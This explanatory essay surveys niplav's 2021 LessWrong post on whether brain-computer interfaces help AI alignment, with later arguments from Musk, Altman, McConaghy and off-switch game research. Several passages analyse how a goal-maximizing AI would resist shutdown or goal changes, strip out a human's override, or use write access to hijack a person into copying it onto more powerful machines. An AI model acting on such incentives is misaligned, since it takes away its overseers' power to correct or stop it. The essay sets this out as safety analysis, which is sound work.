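# Do Brain-Computer Interfaces Help AI Alignment? niplav's 2021 Survey of the Arguments

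## The 2021 post: its occasion, method and conclusion

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* is an essay that the pseudonymous writer niplav posted on 28 August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum long interested in the risks of advanced AI. The essay collects arguments for and against the idea that linking human brains to computers would make advanced AI safer. Elon Musk did much to make the idea famous by giving it as the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. niplav was mostly unpersuaded, and worried that nobody seemed to have written down how the plan would work.

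### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that lets a computer record brain activity (read access), stimulate the brain (write access), or both. Regalado's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* describes Dennis DeGray, who has been paralysed from the neck down since a fall and uses a BCI with read access. He had spent five years in BrainGate, a series of clinical trials in which more than 20 paralysed people have received brain implants, each a silicon probe about as big as a small pill. When a participant thinks of moving a hand, the probe picks up the firing of dozens of neurons, and a computer turns the pattern into cursor movements. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an MIT essay on AI and neural interfaces, covers devices with write access that adjust neural activity in patients whose disorders resist other treatment.

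Unlike DeGray's probe, most BCIs sit outside the brain. The most common kind reads electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Other non-invasive devices measure magnetic fields or shine near-infrared light through the skull. Non-invasive devices need no surgery, but scalp, fat and bone lie between the sensor and the neurons, and no current device can pick out a single neuron from outside. Even electrodes surgically placed on the brain's surface resolve a few millimetres at best. Recording from individual neurons requires electrodes in the tissue itself, which involves the cost and risk of surgery, and the body eventually rejects the implant. In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, the philosopher Robert Long (2021) therefore compares BCIs by how invasive they are, how finely they record, and how much of the brain they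 cover.

### Alignment and the maximizer

Alignment, the other half of niplav's title, means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. Whether a BCI could help with that depends on what one takes an AI system to be, and niplav takes it to be a maximizer: a system that always chooses whatever action best achieves a fixed goal. If a function *U* gives every possible outcome a score, the maximizer picks the action *a*\* with the highest expected score:

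$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

People matter in this formula only to the extent that *U* gives weight to what they want. Take a system whose score is the number of chip designs it completes. If its operators switch it off, it completes no more designs, so actions that keep it running score higher than actions that let it stop. Actions that prevent the operators from changing its goal also score higher, because a system with a new goal will complete fewer chip designs. Almost any other goal would give the same result. Steps of this kind, such as avoiding interference or acquiring resources, are called convergent instrumental strategies, and a system can adopt them without malice or fear of death.

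niplav adopted the model for want of a better one, on the ground that the mathematical descriptions of other kinds of optimization were still unsatisfactory. It comes from what niplav calls the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky story" of AI risk, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. niplav thought the arguments might carry over to the different account of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and declined to judge whether they applied to two further pictures of advanced AI then in circulation. This matters when reading the post. The arguments in which an AI system shuts out or takes over the person connected to it lean heavily on the maximizer; those about cost and speed would stand without it.

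### Musk, Altman and Urban

Musk made the claim in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016), an interview with Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Musk said that people already have a digital extension of themselves in their email, phones and computers, but the connection between it and the cortex is too slow. With a faster connection, he said, "effectively you become an AI human symbiote". If anyone who wants this can have it, he argued, "then we solve the control problem as well", because there is no evil dictator AI to fear when "we are the AI, collectively".

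People who quote the interview tend to leave out that Musk presented his picture of the future as a prediction and the best alternative he could come up with, and said he was not advocating it. They also tend to leave out which danger he had in mind. At least at first, he worried most that a company, a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency would get hold of a very powerful AI, and much less that the AI would act on its own. Spreading the technology widely is a natural answer to that worry, but a much less obvious answer to the control problem as alignment researchers usually mean it, in which nobody controls the system, including its owner.

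By the following year Musk had an argument that did address the AI itself. He gave it to the blogger Tim Urban, whose long illustrated article, Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017), is still the fullest statement of Neuralink's original purpose. The argument starts from bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between person and machine. Someone typing on a phone with two thumbs puts out so little that an AI system gains almost nothing by waiting for them and is "just going to go by itself", as Musk put it. He argued that the more separate the AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. With a fast enough link, it would instead become a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system (the seat of drives and emotions) and the cortex, and would relate to the cortex roughly as the cortex relates to the limbic system. Billions of people with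 such a layer would then decide about the future together and keep one another in check.

Urban admitted that he found this idea hard to hold on to. One night it "suddenly clicked" that the AI would be him, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he left them both confused. He also objected to Musk that even with an interface to the whole brain, a person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk granted that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

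In a short 2017 essay, *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". A merge in his sense does not require a BCI. People could plug electrodes into their brains or "just become really close friends with a chatbot", and he thought phones and social media feeds had already begun the process. His later public language is different. The Nation (2026) places the essay alongside a recent statement in which he speaks of tools to "augment and elevate people".

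niplav was prompted to write by *Musk's non-missing mood* (2021), a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher and grantmaker on AI risk. Muehlhauser took Musk at his word that he had founded Neuralink to prevent an AI catastrophe, and admired him for acting on his fears. But he was not optimistic that BCIs could prevent one, and for his reasons he pointed to the second chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). niplav objected that the chapter deals with a different question. Bostrom considers whether BCIs could be a way of building a superintelligence, not whether the result would be aligned, or easier to align than other kinds.

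This description of the chapter is correct. In *SRG 4*, notes for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) summarizes Bostrom's case: implants carry serious health risks, the senses people already have are hard to compete with as channels into the brain, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. None of these points concerns alignment. But Muehlhauser's citation was still relevant, because Musk's argument depends on bandwidth. If the link to the outside world is not what limits human thought, a faster link will do less to keep people level with AI than Musk supposed. The chapter does not discuss using brain recordings to train AI systems better, as Long also notes in a footnote.

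### How niplav went about it

niplav claims no expertise: "I am neither a neuroscientist nor an AI alignment researcher". Before writing, niplav made what the post calls a cursory internet search for a good statement of the case for BCIs, and asked on LessWrong and on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open AI research group. That turned up some useful arguments and no text that met niplav's standards. The counter-arguments existed mostly as short remarks on Twitter. So niplav tried to state the best case on each side, reconstructing the arguments that "many AI alignment researchers tacitly believe". There is no experiment in the post and almost no neuroscience. Its value lies in getting onto the page what people in the field had been saying to each other, and a reader has to take on trust that they were in fact saying it.

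Some of it was already in print. A commenter soon pointed to a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, whose passage on merging cites works going back to 1992. niplav replied that the list was impressive and admitted doing little research beforehand. The current LessWrong version of the post does not discuss the survey.

The post discusses Urban's article, which was missing from the original version. Another commenter supplied the link, warning that the article was 37,000 words long, and niplav wished it had arrived "before writing my 2,500 words". niplav then added a long quotation and a reply, announcing the change in the comments with "Short version: I am not convinced." A later revision incorporated Long's post of 7 November 2021, which niplav calls excellent and which itself quotes niplav. The essay dates from August 2021, but parts of it are at least ten weeks newer.

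### The arguments in outline

niplav also took from Long a three-part division of the subject, which Long credits to an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. *Enhancement* means using BCIs to make people think faster or better. *Merging* means joining a person and an AI system so closely that they are said to act as one agent, though Long adds that it is "not entirely clear" what the proposals amount to. An *alignment aid* uses data recorded from the brain to improve the methods for training AI systems. Enhancement and merging would need both read and write access, and probably breakthroughs in implants, whereas Long thinks an alignment aid might need only read access, perhaps through the non-invasive devices of 2021.

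niplav's arguments fit this division fairly well. For enhancement, the post lists quick lookup of facts, better memory, and the direct exchange of mental models between people; at the far end are humans intelligent enough to head off a catastrophe or to make superintelligent machines unnecessary. Better access to living brains might also advance neuroscience, and with it the emulation of whole brains on computers. On the other side, developers of more powerful AI would get the same devices as safety researchers, intelligence might grow without wisdom, and vastly enhanced people could be dangerous themselves. Under merging, niplav considers feeding a person's values, thinking or decisions into an AI system. The objections are that a system with write access could hijack the person, that a misaligned one would have reason to remove them, that slow humans would hold back the pair, and that most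 such schemes come down to faster interaction. The proposal to use a person's brain signals as a reward for an AI system appears in the post under merging, but in Long's scheme it would count as an alignment aid, along with his own suggestions for learning human values from brain data. Opportunity cost weighs against all of it: the same effort might achieve more elsewhere.

### The verdict

niplav began the exercise thinking that BCI research was good for alignment on balance, but that other work, about as easy to make progress on, had a much higher expected value (the value of the possible results, each weighted by its probability). The example given is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. At the end niplav "still basically" held that view, and had raised the expected value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5. The figure comes with the remark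 that niplav had not thought about it very much.

The factor of 1.5 multiplies a starting value that niplav never states, and it doesn't measure the chance that BCIs will work. If niplav had at first rated interpretability ten times as valuable as BCI research, the ratio would fall to 10/1.5, or a little under seven, and the advice to someone choosing between the two would stay the same.

niplav went no further because a BCI speeds up the interaction between people and AI systems by a constant factor without changing its nature, and gives alignment research no lead over research on making AI more capable. niplav also worried that Musk had built a company on a vision with "no clearly articulated path to success", and asked for someone to write the path down so that effort could move towards BCIs or away from them.

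The post drew a modest response. LessWrong's index page for the subject, *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, lists it with 35 points, a rough measure of readers' votes, and six comments. Long's post has 43 points. Two later posts on the same page scored far higher, including "We have to Upgrade", a 2023 post by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, with 131.

niplav's opinion had moved little by 16 April 2023, when someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked, in *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, whether connecting AI models to human brains could help them understand human values. niplav linked to Long for a different view and gave two reasons for doubt: it is bad to give unaligned AI systems access to one's neural state, and merging is "under-defined". The reply also contains a point that is not in the 2021 conclusion. The questioner had assumed that alignment is hard because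 AI models would struggle to understand what people value. For niplav the difficulty lay in "making cognition aimable at all", that is, in getting a system to pursue any chosen goal, and on that view a clearer reading of human values would leave the main problem where it was.

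## Arguments about merging a person with an AI system

niplav could find no public explanation of what it would mean for a person to merge with an AI system, and so worked through the possible meanings. In most of them the person supplies something that the AI system would otherwise work out for itself, and the BCI carries it across.

### What the link would carry

Most directly, the person could supply values. The AI system presents a set of outcomes, the person's brain activity signals how desirable each one is, and the system looks for ways to reach the highest-rated one. The person could also give these ratings by typing a number from one to ten, but a BCI would collect more of them per hour and might pick up reactions that the person never puts into words. Connecting the system to the part of the brain that holds a person's values would make ratings unnecessary, but niplav doubts that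 such a part exists, because brains do not seem to store what people want for its own sake separately from what they want as a means to something else. Relying on ratings is also a problem because a system that maximizes them gains from anything that raises them, including a change in the person who gives them.

The person could also supply cognition. Developers would identify the parts of an AI system most likely to go wrong and have people do the work of those parts instead. In niplav's example, people do the long-term planning and the system plans only a short way ahead. People could also predict other people's behavior, if humanity decided that AI systems should not model human minds. The BCI would carry the plans and predictions. Anyone who writes a project plan and hands the steps to an AI agent already does much the same with a keyboard, and a BCI would mainly let them revise the plan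 more often.

A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. If the person supplies the policy, either they can override what the system does, or the system takes its actions directly from their brain activity. The nearest equivalent without a BCI is a stop button, and the BCI's advantage is a faster reaction time. niplav includes this reading for completeness but objects that the system would have a strong incentive to remove the override.

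Some alignment researchers have proposed AI systems that take the actions their overseer would approve of, rather than those that best reach a goal. With a BCI, niplav suggests, the overseer might follow such a system's reasoning as it happens and reject bad steps, such as an attempt to hide one line of thought inside another. Most of the information would flow from the machine to the person. A screen can show it too, so a BCI helps only to the extent that it lets the person understand the reasoning faster than they could read it.

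### Whether merging is only faster interaction

niplav's own conclusion is that most proposals for merging come down to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can probably do everything that a person with a BCI can do: give feedback, inspect a neural network, analyse how a system chooses its actions. If none of these makes a system aligned at ordinary speed, doing them faster will not help much. niplav puts it as arithmetic. Suppose BCIs make people twice as good at supervising AI systems. Once the systems become twice as capable, the advantage has gone.

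This is mostly right for the four readings above, though speed does matter, since a veto is useless if it arrives after the act. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued that speed would improve safety. According to FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin*, he would use BCIs to cut the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, so that people can take part in each decision and have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI. But transmission is only part of the delay. If someone needs ten seconds to judge a plan and two to type the answer, a perfect link saves a sixth of the time. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* likewise argued that the bottleneck is human thinking speed, not bandwidth, and that an advanced AI trying to help would understand very well what people told it in ordinary speech.

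niplav's reduction does miss two things that keyboards cannot do. They cannot record involuntary brain signals, which might be useful for training, and they cannot alter the activity of the user's brain. The second is a real difference in kind, but it is mostly a reason for worry.

Musk and Urban described an AI that would feel like part of the self, which is not quite the same as faster interaction. niplav replies that Musk's comparison with the cortex and the limbic system is imperfect, because the limbic system is not an optimizer with its own goals that is more intelligent than the cortex. This reply seems good, because the link could make the AI's ideas feel like the person's own, but the ideas would still serve the goals of the system that produced them. If those goals were wrong, the person would find it harder to notice because the AI felt like part of the self.

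One version of merging escapes the reduction. In a passage that a commenter quoted under niplav's post, Sotala and Yampolskiy consider a prosthetic extension of the brain that uses the brain's own architecture and integrates with it gradually. A person extended this way might stay roughly human and keep their original values, and there would be no second optimizer whose goals could conflict with theirs. They also warn that connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could change the person's values. The AI systems that alignment researchers worry about are very unlike a brain, so the safe version of the proposal would leave those systems unchanged.

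### Why an unaligned system would remove the person

If the link works but connects a person to a maximizer with the wrong goal, the maximizer gains by removing the person's influence, because the person can override it or change its goal. Avoiding such interference is a convergent instrumental strategy. The maximizer could remove that influence without injuring anyone, by ignoring the person's signals. niplav concludes that merging can help with alignment only if the system is already aligned or is not a maximizer.

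Carl Shulman, a researcher connected with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote that creating aligned AI through a BCI "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). He added that the aligned AI could provide the link later if people still wanted it. A commenter on niplav's post quoted this remark, along with Shulman's report that the institute had looked into BCIs from time to time without publishing anything. niplav found the comment especially relevant and wondered why the work had stayed unpublished.

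If both arguments are right, merging adds very little to safety, because it fails with an unaligned system and isn't needed with an aligned one. But both arguments rely on a strict division between aligned and unaligned systems. A system might aim at what a person wants while being unsure what that is, and so could have a reason to keep the person involved.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it would. In their model a machine is considering an action worth *U* to a human. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the machine off. The machine's goal is to get as much value for the human as possible, but it does not know *U*. Write π(*U*) for the probability that the human allows an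 action worth *U*. The machine's incentive to wait is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. If Δ is positive, the machine's best option is to leave the off switch alone.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12 to the human. Acting at once yields −1 on average, and switching off yields 0. A rational human allows the action when it is worth +10 and blocks it when it is worth −12, so waiting for the human's decision yields 5 on average. The machine defers because that decision depends on the action's value, which the machine doesn't know. If the human makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, waiting yields 5 − 11*e* on average, which stays above zero until the human is wrong about 45% of the time.

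If the machine is instead certain that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly vetoes it 10% of the time, waiting yields 9 on average and acting yields 10, so the machine acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a machine that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a human who never makes mistakes. They don't think this is always bad, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

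This qualifies niplav's objection. A maximizer need not gain by removing a human who can interfere if it is maximizing that human's preferences and is unsure what they are. But the game assumes both conditions, and meeting them is most of the alignment problem. niplav's objection still holds for a system whose score is the number of chip designs it completes, because a human veto carries no information about chip designs. If an action would produce ten designs and the human blocks it three times in ten, the system completes ten by acting and an average of seven by waiting.

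In this game, a BCI that conveys a person's preferences well can also make the machine less likely to defer, because it reduces the uncertainty that gave the machine a reason to defer. Neither niplav nor Shulman draws this conclusion. For the same action and a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 3.9 at even odds, so the machine waits. Suppose brain data then moves its estimate to 95% in favour of +10. Acting is now worth 8.9 and waiting about 8.5, so the machine acts without asking. If the 95% is accurate, the person does slightly better on average. If the decoder has made the machine overconfident, the person has lost the veto when it was needed. A BCI could also make the machine more likely to defer by helping the human judge better. With an error rate of 1%, waiting would be worth about 9.4, and the machine would defer again.

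Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related limit of their model, which is that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. Given another source, a machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself. A device that reads the brain would be such a source. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) comes closer to this case, because its human signals preferences and its robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. If the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it remains uncertain about those preferences. For BCIs, this would mean that a decoder of human preferences has to report how uncertain its estimates are. Maximizing the machine's uncertainty would not work, because it would leave the machine unable to identify actions worth proposing.

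### Write access and takeover

With write access, a bad system might use the person instead of only shutting them out. Researchers usually imagine that an advanced AI system would at first be confined to computers, with only indirect contact with the outside world. niplav argues that a system with write access to someone's nervous system could hijack them more easily, and could have them start copies of it on machines with more computing power or with access to factories. People have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but none at resisting signals sent directly into their neurons. Limiting the link to a few bits and a few brain regions would make it less useful, and might not prevent hijacking, because the brain is not modular.

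Read-only access removes most of this danger. The remaining danger, niplav says, is that the system would learn about human psychology more quickly. A system could also mislead the people inspecting it through whatever they look at, with or without a BCI.

Brain stimulation in patients gives the fear some support, but only for its first step. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to a chosen region. It is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and doctors have also tried it against obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. A depression treatment that works by electric current changes mood from outside, so this is possible in principle. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes AI-driven "closed-loop" systems, which read neural activity and adjust the stimulation in response, so a person doesn't have to set each pulse. But shifting a mood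 is far from steering a choice, and further still from making someone carry out a plan such as copying a program to another machine. For that, a system would have to know which patterns of activity make up the plan in that particular brain, and have electrodes fine enough to produce them. Existing treatments need neither. niplav's scenario depends on much better implants, or on an AI system that learns to do a great deal with poor ones.

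Erler and Müller raise a more ordinary version of the worry in *AI as IA* (2023), their chapter on AI and human enhancement. The hijacker is a malicious third party who breaks into the device, and the remedies are security standards and liability for manufacturers.

The hijacker could also be a government. niplav refers readers to a 2020 essay on BCIs and permanent totalitarian rule, while noting that it does not deal with alignment. According to the essay, dictatorships fall mostly from within, through revolts and coups, because careful dissenters can hide what they think. Devices that read the brain could expose these dissenters, and devices that stimulate it could punish or prevent disloyal thoughts. Since nuclear weapons already protect a state against conquest, dictatorships would no longer collapse. Democracies would still occasionally become dictatorships, so free countries would become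 rarer over the centuries.

Restricting BCIs to read access helps much less here, because surveillance requires only reading. The argument's weak point is its assumption that only dictators would benefit. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suggested that American and Chinese leaders might use brain-reading to prove to each other that they were being honest about an AI treaty. The argument also requires that devices can decode political opinions and that most of a population wears them, and advanced AI may well arrive before either happens. Even so, the argument counts against any plan for AI safety that begins by putting BCIs on everyone.

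### Whether the missing account now exists

niplav's complaint in 2021 was that a whole company rested on a plan nobody had written down. Musk's stated purpose has changed little since. In January 2026, Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reported that he still presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go awry. Erler and Müller found the details of how people would merge with AI "much less clear" than the reasons for doing it. Other people have written more, and one of them does describe a mechanism.

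Trent McConaghy, an engineer and entrepreneur, calls his plan "bci/acc", or brain-computer interface accelerationism. In his *bci/acc* slides, he rejects several other responses to superintelligence. For instance, he argues that a cage fails because people are gullible, and that safeguards added to a finished system fail because users keep finding ways around them. His answer to the question "Can we actually align something 1000x smarter than us?" is "Start with 1x", and he would align the AI while it grows.

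McConaghy explained the steps in an early 2024 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism*. A person would get a silicon co-processor weaker than their own brain. The brain would give it constant feedback, much as companies train chatbots on human ratings, but for one person and in real time. As the bandwidth of the link increased, the co-processor would go from a tenth of the brain's power to equal power, and eventually to a thousand times as much. When the body died, the person would carry on in silicon. To get there quickly, McConaghy would first sell headsets that need no surgery, for uses such as silent text messaging, hoping that customers who want better performance will eventually accept implants.

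This is the kind of path niplav asked for, and it includes a way for the co-processor to become safe. Feedback can correct a system while the person understands what the system is doing, and McConaghy expects that to work until the silicon side is perhaps two to five times as powerful as the brain. The plan is weakest beyond that point, when safety matters most. McConaghy hopes that it will still feel like the same person, but he concedes that it would claim to be the same person whether or not it was. Jim Rutt, the host, objected that such a link would be the ideal way for a malevolent AI to hack people. McConaghy agreed that this was a risk, and that an AI might get in by pretending to be the user. Rutt also objected that AI systems without a human attached might win the race, which McConaghy called an open question. The plan tries to make people strong enough to compete with those systems,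 but it does nothing to align them.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) is much less ambitious and is about making AI easier to use. It announces that OpenAI has joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a research company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. Merge Labs wants to combine biology, devices and AI in interfaces with far higher bandwidth. OpenAI says that BCIs will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI", and that AI will help by working out what people intend from "limited and noisy signals". The word "safe" appears once, to describe the interface. The AI would have to be trying to interpret people's intentions correctly, and the statement does not discuss what happens if it is not.

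Naomi Bashkansky spent a year and a half on OpenAI's safety and alignment team, according to Calcalist's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy*. In July 2026 she left for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain activity, recorded without surgery, into text. The Wait But Why article on Neuralink had inspired one of Conduit's founders to go into the field. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a headband in 2027 that turns her reactions to a chart into instructions for an AI agent. In her scenario, by 2030 AI companies train their models to take her encoded thoughts directly and Conduit has begun work on write access, and by 2035 the AI feels like another limb.

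She calls this "a human-in-the-loop vision of the future", and it addresses one way AI can go wrong. Without the headband, she writes, using an AI is like talking to a powerful alien that is "trying its best to be helpful but isn't sure what I want". Better decoding would reduce such misunderstandings, but in her comparison the AI is already trying to help. She leaves it to society to decide how superhuman AI becomes.

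The human also has less control than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. In the scene set in 2027, Bashkansky has switched on automatic sending, so every ten seconds the software guesses what she wants and passes it to the agent without asking her. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate. The agent decides that one of her charts needs updating before she shows it to anyone, and starts updating it.

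## Faster and smarter people: the argument and what implants do so far

A BCI could help with AI safety by making people better at thinking, even without connecting them to an AI system. Writing and computers have improved human thought, and niplav suggests that BCIs could improve it as much or more.

### What enhancement would add

People can already use a phone for some of niplav's examples, such as looking something up on Wikipedia during a conversation or handing simple mental work to a computer, though a BCI would be a few seconds faster. Better memory would be a bigger change. niplav imagines a BCI that raises working memory, the number of things a person can hold in mind at once, from about seven items to about eleven. A researcher could then keep more of a long argument in mind, for which notes on paper are a clumsy substitute.

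The most ambitious example is the exchange of mental models, in which someone who understands a complicated system would send that understanding to a colleague instead of spending a week explaining it. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that this will not work for physical skills. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the control of her muscles and years of correcting her own errors, so her brain activity would not fit another person's body. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts into a brain, and those are what an alignment researcher would want to send. Because no two brains are wired alike, they would also have to be translated from one brain to another. A commenter under niplav's post who wanted to link human brains accepted that AI systems would almost certainly have to learn that translation.

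niplav thought it would be useful to estimate whether BCIs could matter as much as language, writing or the internet, but did not attempt it. The size of the gain turns out to matter less than one might expect.

### What a constant-factor advantage buys

niplav calls the constant-factor objection central but does not estimate how long the advantage would last. If AI capability doubles every *T* months and a BCI makes people *k* times better at supervising AI, the advantage lasts for

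$$t = T \log_2 k$$

months. With *T* = 6, a doubling of human ability buys six months, a tenfold gain about 20, and a hundredfold gain about 40. Because of the logarithm, even an enormous enhancement buys only a few years.

The six-month figure is an assumption, but measured figures are in the same range. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent data. With a four-month doubling time, doubling human ability would gain four months, and increasing it tenfold would gain about 13.

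BCIs will improve too, so the human advantage need not stay constant, but they improve slowly. A commenter on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the write-up of a meeting on brain technology and AI safety, cites an estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 7.4 years. With *T* = 6, AI capability doubles almost 15 times in that period.

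This calculation relies on METR's measure of task length, but an AI system that completes tasks twice as long may not be twice as hard to supervise. Checking work is often easier than doing it. A mathematician can verify in a week a proof that took years to find. If the difficulty of supervision grew only as the square root of capability, every delay above would be twice as long. If it grew faster than capability, perhaps because the systems learned to hide their mistakes, the delays would be shorter.

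A short delay is still worth having if researchers can finish something useful in that time. Six extra months would help them a great deal if they were four months away from a working alignment method, but very little if they had no idea how to proceed.

The formula also fits supervision better than research. Supervisors have to keep up with each new system, so a fixed advantage helps them less as AI improves. Researchers who work twice as fast for five years do ten years of work, and any method they discover remains available after AI capability next doubles. So the constant factor is a weaker objection for alignment research than niplav suggests, provided that the people building more capable AI don't speed up too.

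### People as the bottleneck

niplav argues that the weaker member limits what a team of people and AI systems can do, so people become the limit once the AI is stronger than they are. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which people work 20 and an AI system works 80. If the AI becomes infinitely fast, the job still takes 20 hours, so the team is at most five times as fast as before. If a BCI then doubles the people's speed, the job takes 10 hours, and the limit rises to ten times the original speed.

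In general, if people account for a fraction *h* of the original time and become *k* times faster, while the AI becomes *a* times faster, the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{h/k + (1-h)/a}$$

Doubling human speed cuts the job only from 100 hours to 90 if the AI stays at its original speed, but halves the remaining time if the AI is infinitely fast. A BCI therefore helps a team most when the AI is much faster than the people, but a competitor can then save even more time by removing the people altogether. niplav expects AI-only systems to outcompete the teams for this reason, and adds that the AI's concepts may become so alien that translating them for people takes up a growing share of the time.

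People might still be worth the wait if they made the results better. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in 2024 by pooling 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding an AI system helped when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. However, the experiments measured performance, and a person can be worth keeping for safety even if they lower the average score.

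That depends on whether the person catches the dangerous errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people now do so reliably. Their paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. AI agents produce plans and actions faster than anyone can review them, and users who must approve step after step stop paying attention. Experienced programmers start to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who rely on automation for long enough also lose the skills they would need to take over.

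In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns proposes to study whether BCIs could support real-time human oversight within five years. If a supervisor has stopped paying attention, a faster link would only deliver careless approvals sooner. A BCI that detected wandering attention and paused the agent might do more good than one that sped up the user.

### How fast people are

Musk's case for Neuralink depends on the assumption that people think much faster than they can type or speak. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) conclude that people don't, and estimate that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

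They calculate this rate by counting how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube, which has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, for about 5.5 seconds. That is about 12 bits per second with very little movement. The figure of 10 is only an order of magnitude, though. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected range from 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 39 for speech in 17 languages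 and as much as 50 for recognizing objects. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit far more, 1.6 billion bits per second.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could "just use a telephone". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around this limit on conscious thought. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought the rate could be much higher if one counted unconscious processes such as walking.

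Sauerbrei's reservation matters little for AI safety, since supervising an AI system is a conscious task. Jiang raises the more relevant reservation that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Even the speedcuber had to show what he had perceived by turning the cube. Musk's argument depends on such a stream, but nobody has found one.

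Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes high-bandwidth implants, accepts that behavior runs at less than 50 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he points out that a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the number itself takes up very little data. Similarly, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to recover a short message. This is a good reason to build implants with more electrodes, which would make the message more accurate and the experience more natural for the patient, but it is no reason to expect faster thought.

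### What implants do so far

Speech implants have become fast enough for daily life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man who can no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Over nearly two years, he used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, communicated almost two million words, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute and judged 92% of his sentences to be at least mostly correct. In formal tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got more than 99% of words right.

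Other implants have been somewhat faster under research conditions. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports a record of 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. The table converts these speeds into bits using Zheng and Meister's figures of five characters a word and one bit a character.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second, roughly |
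|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Speech implant in daily use at home, 2026 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |

The best implants are faster than typing with two thumbs on a phone, Musk's example of a slow connection, and about half as fast as talking. An implant that reached conversational speed would let a thumb-typist communicate a little over four times as fast, which dictation already does. With *T* = 6, that speedup would gain 13 months.

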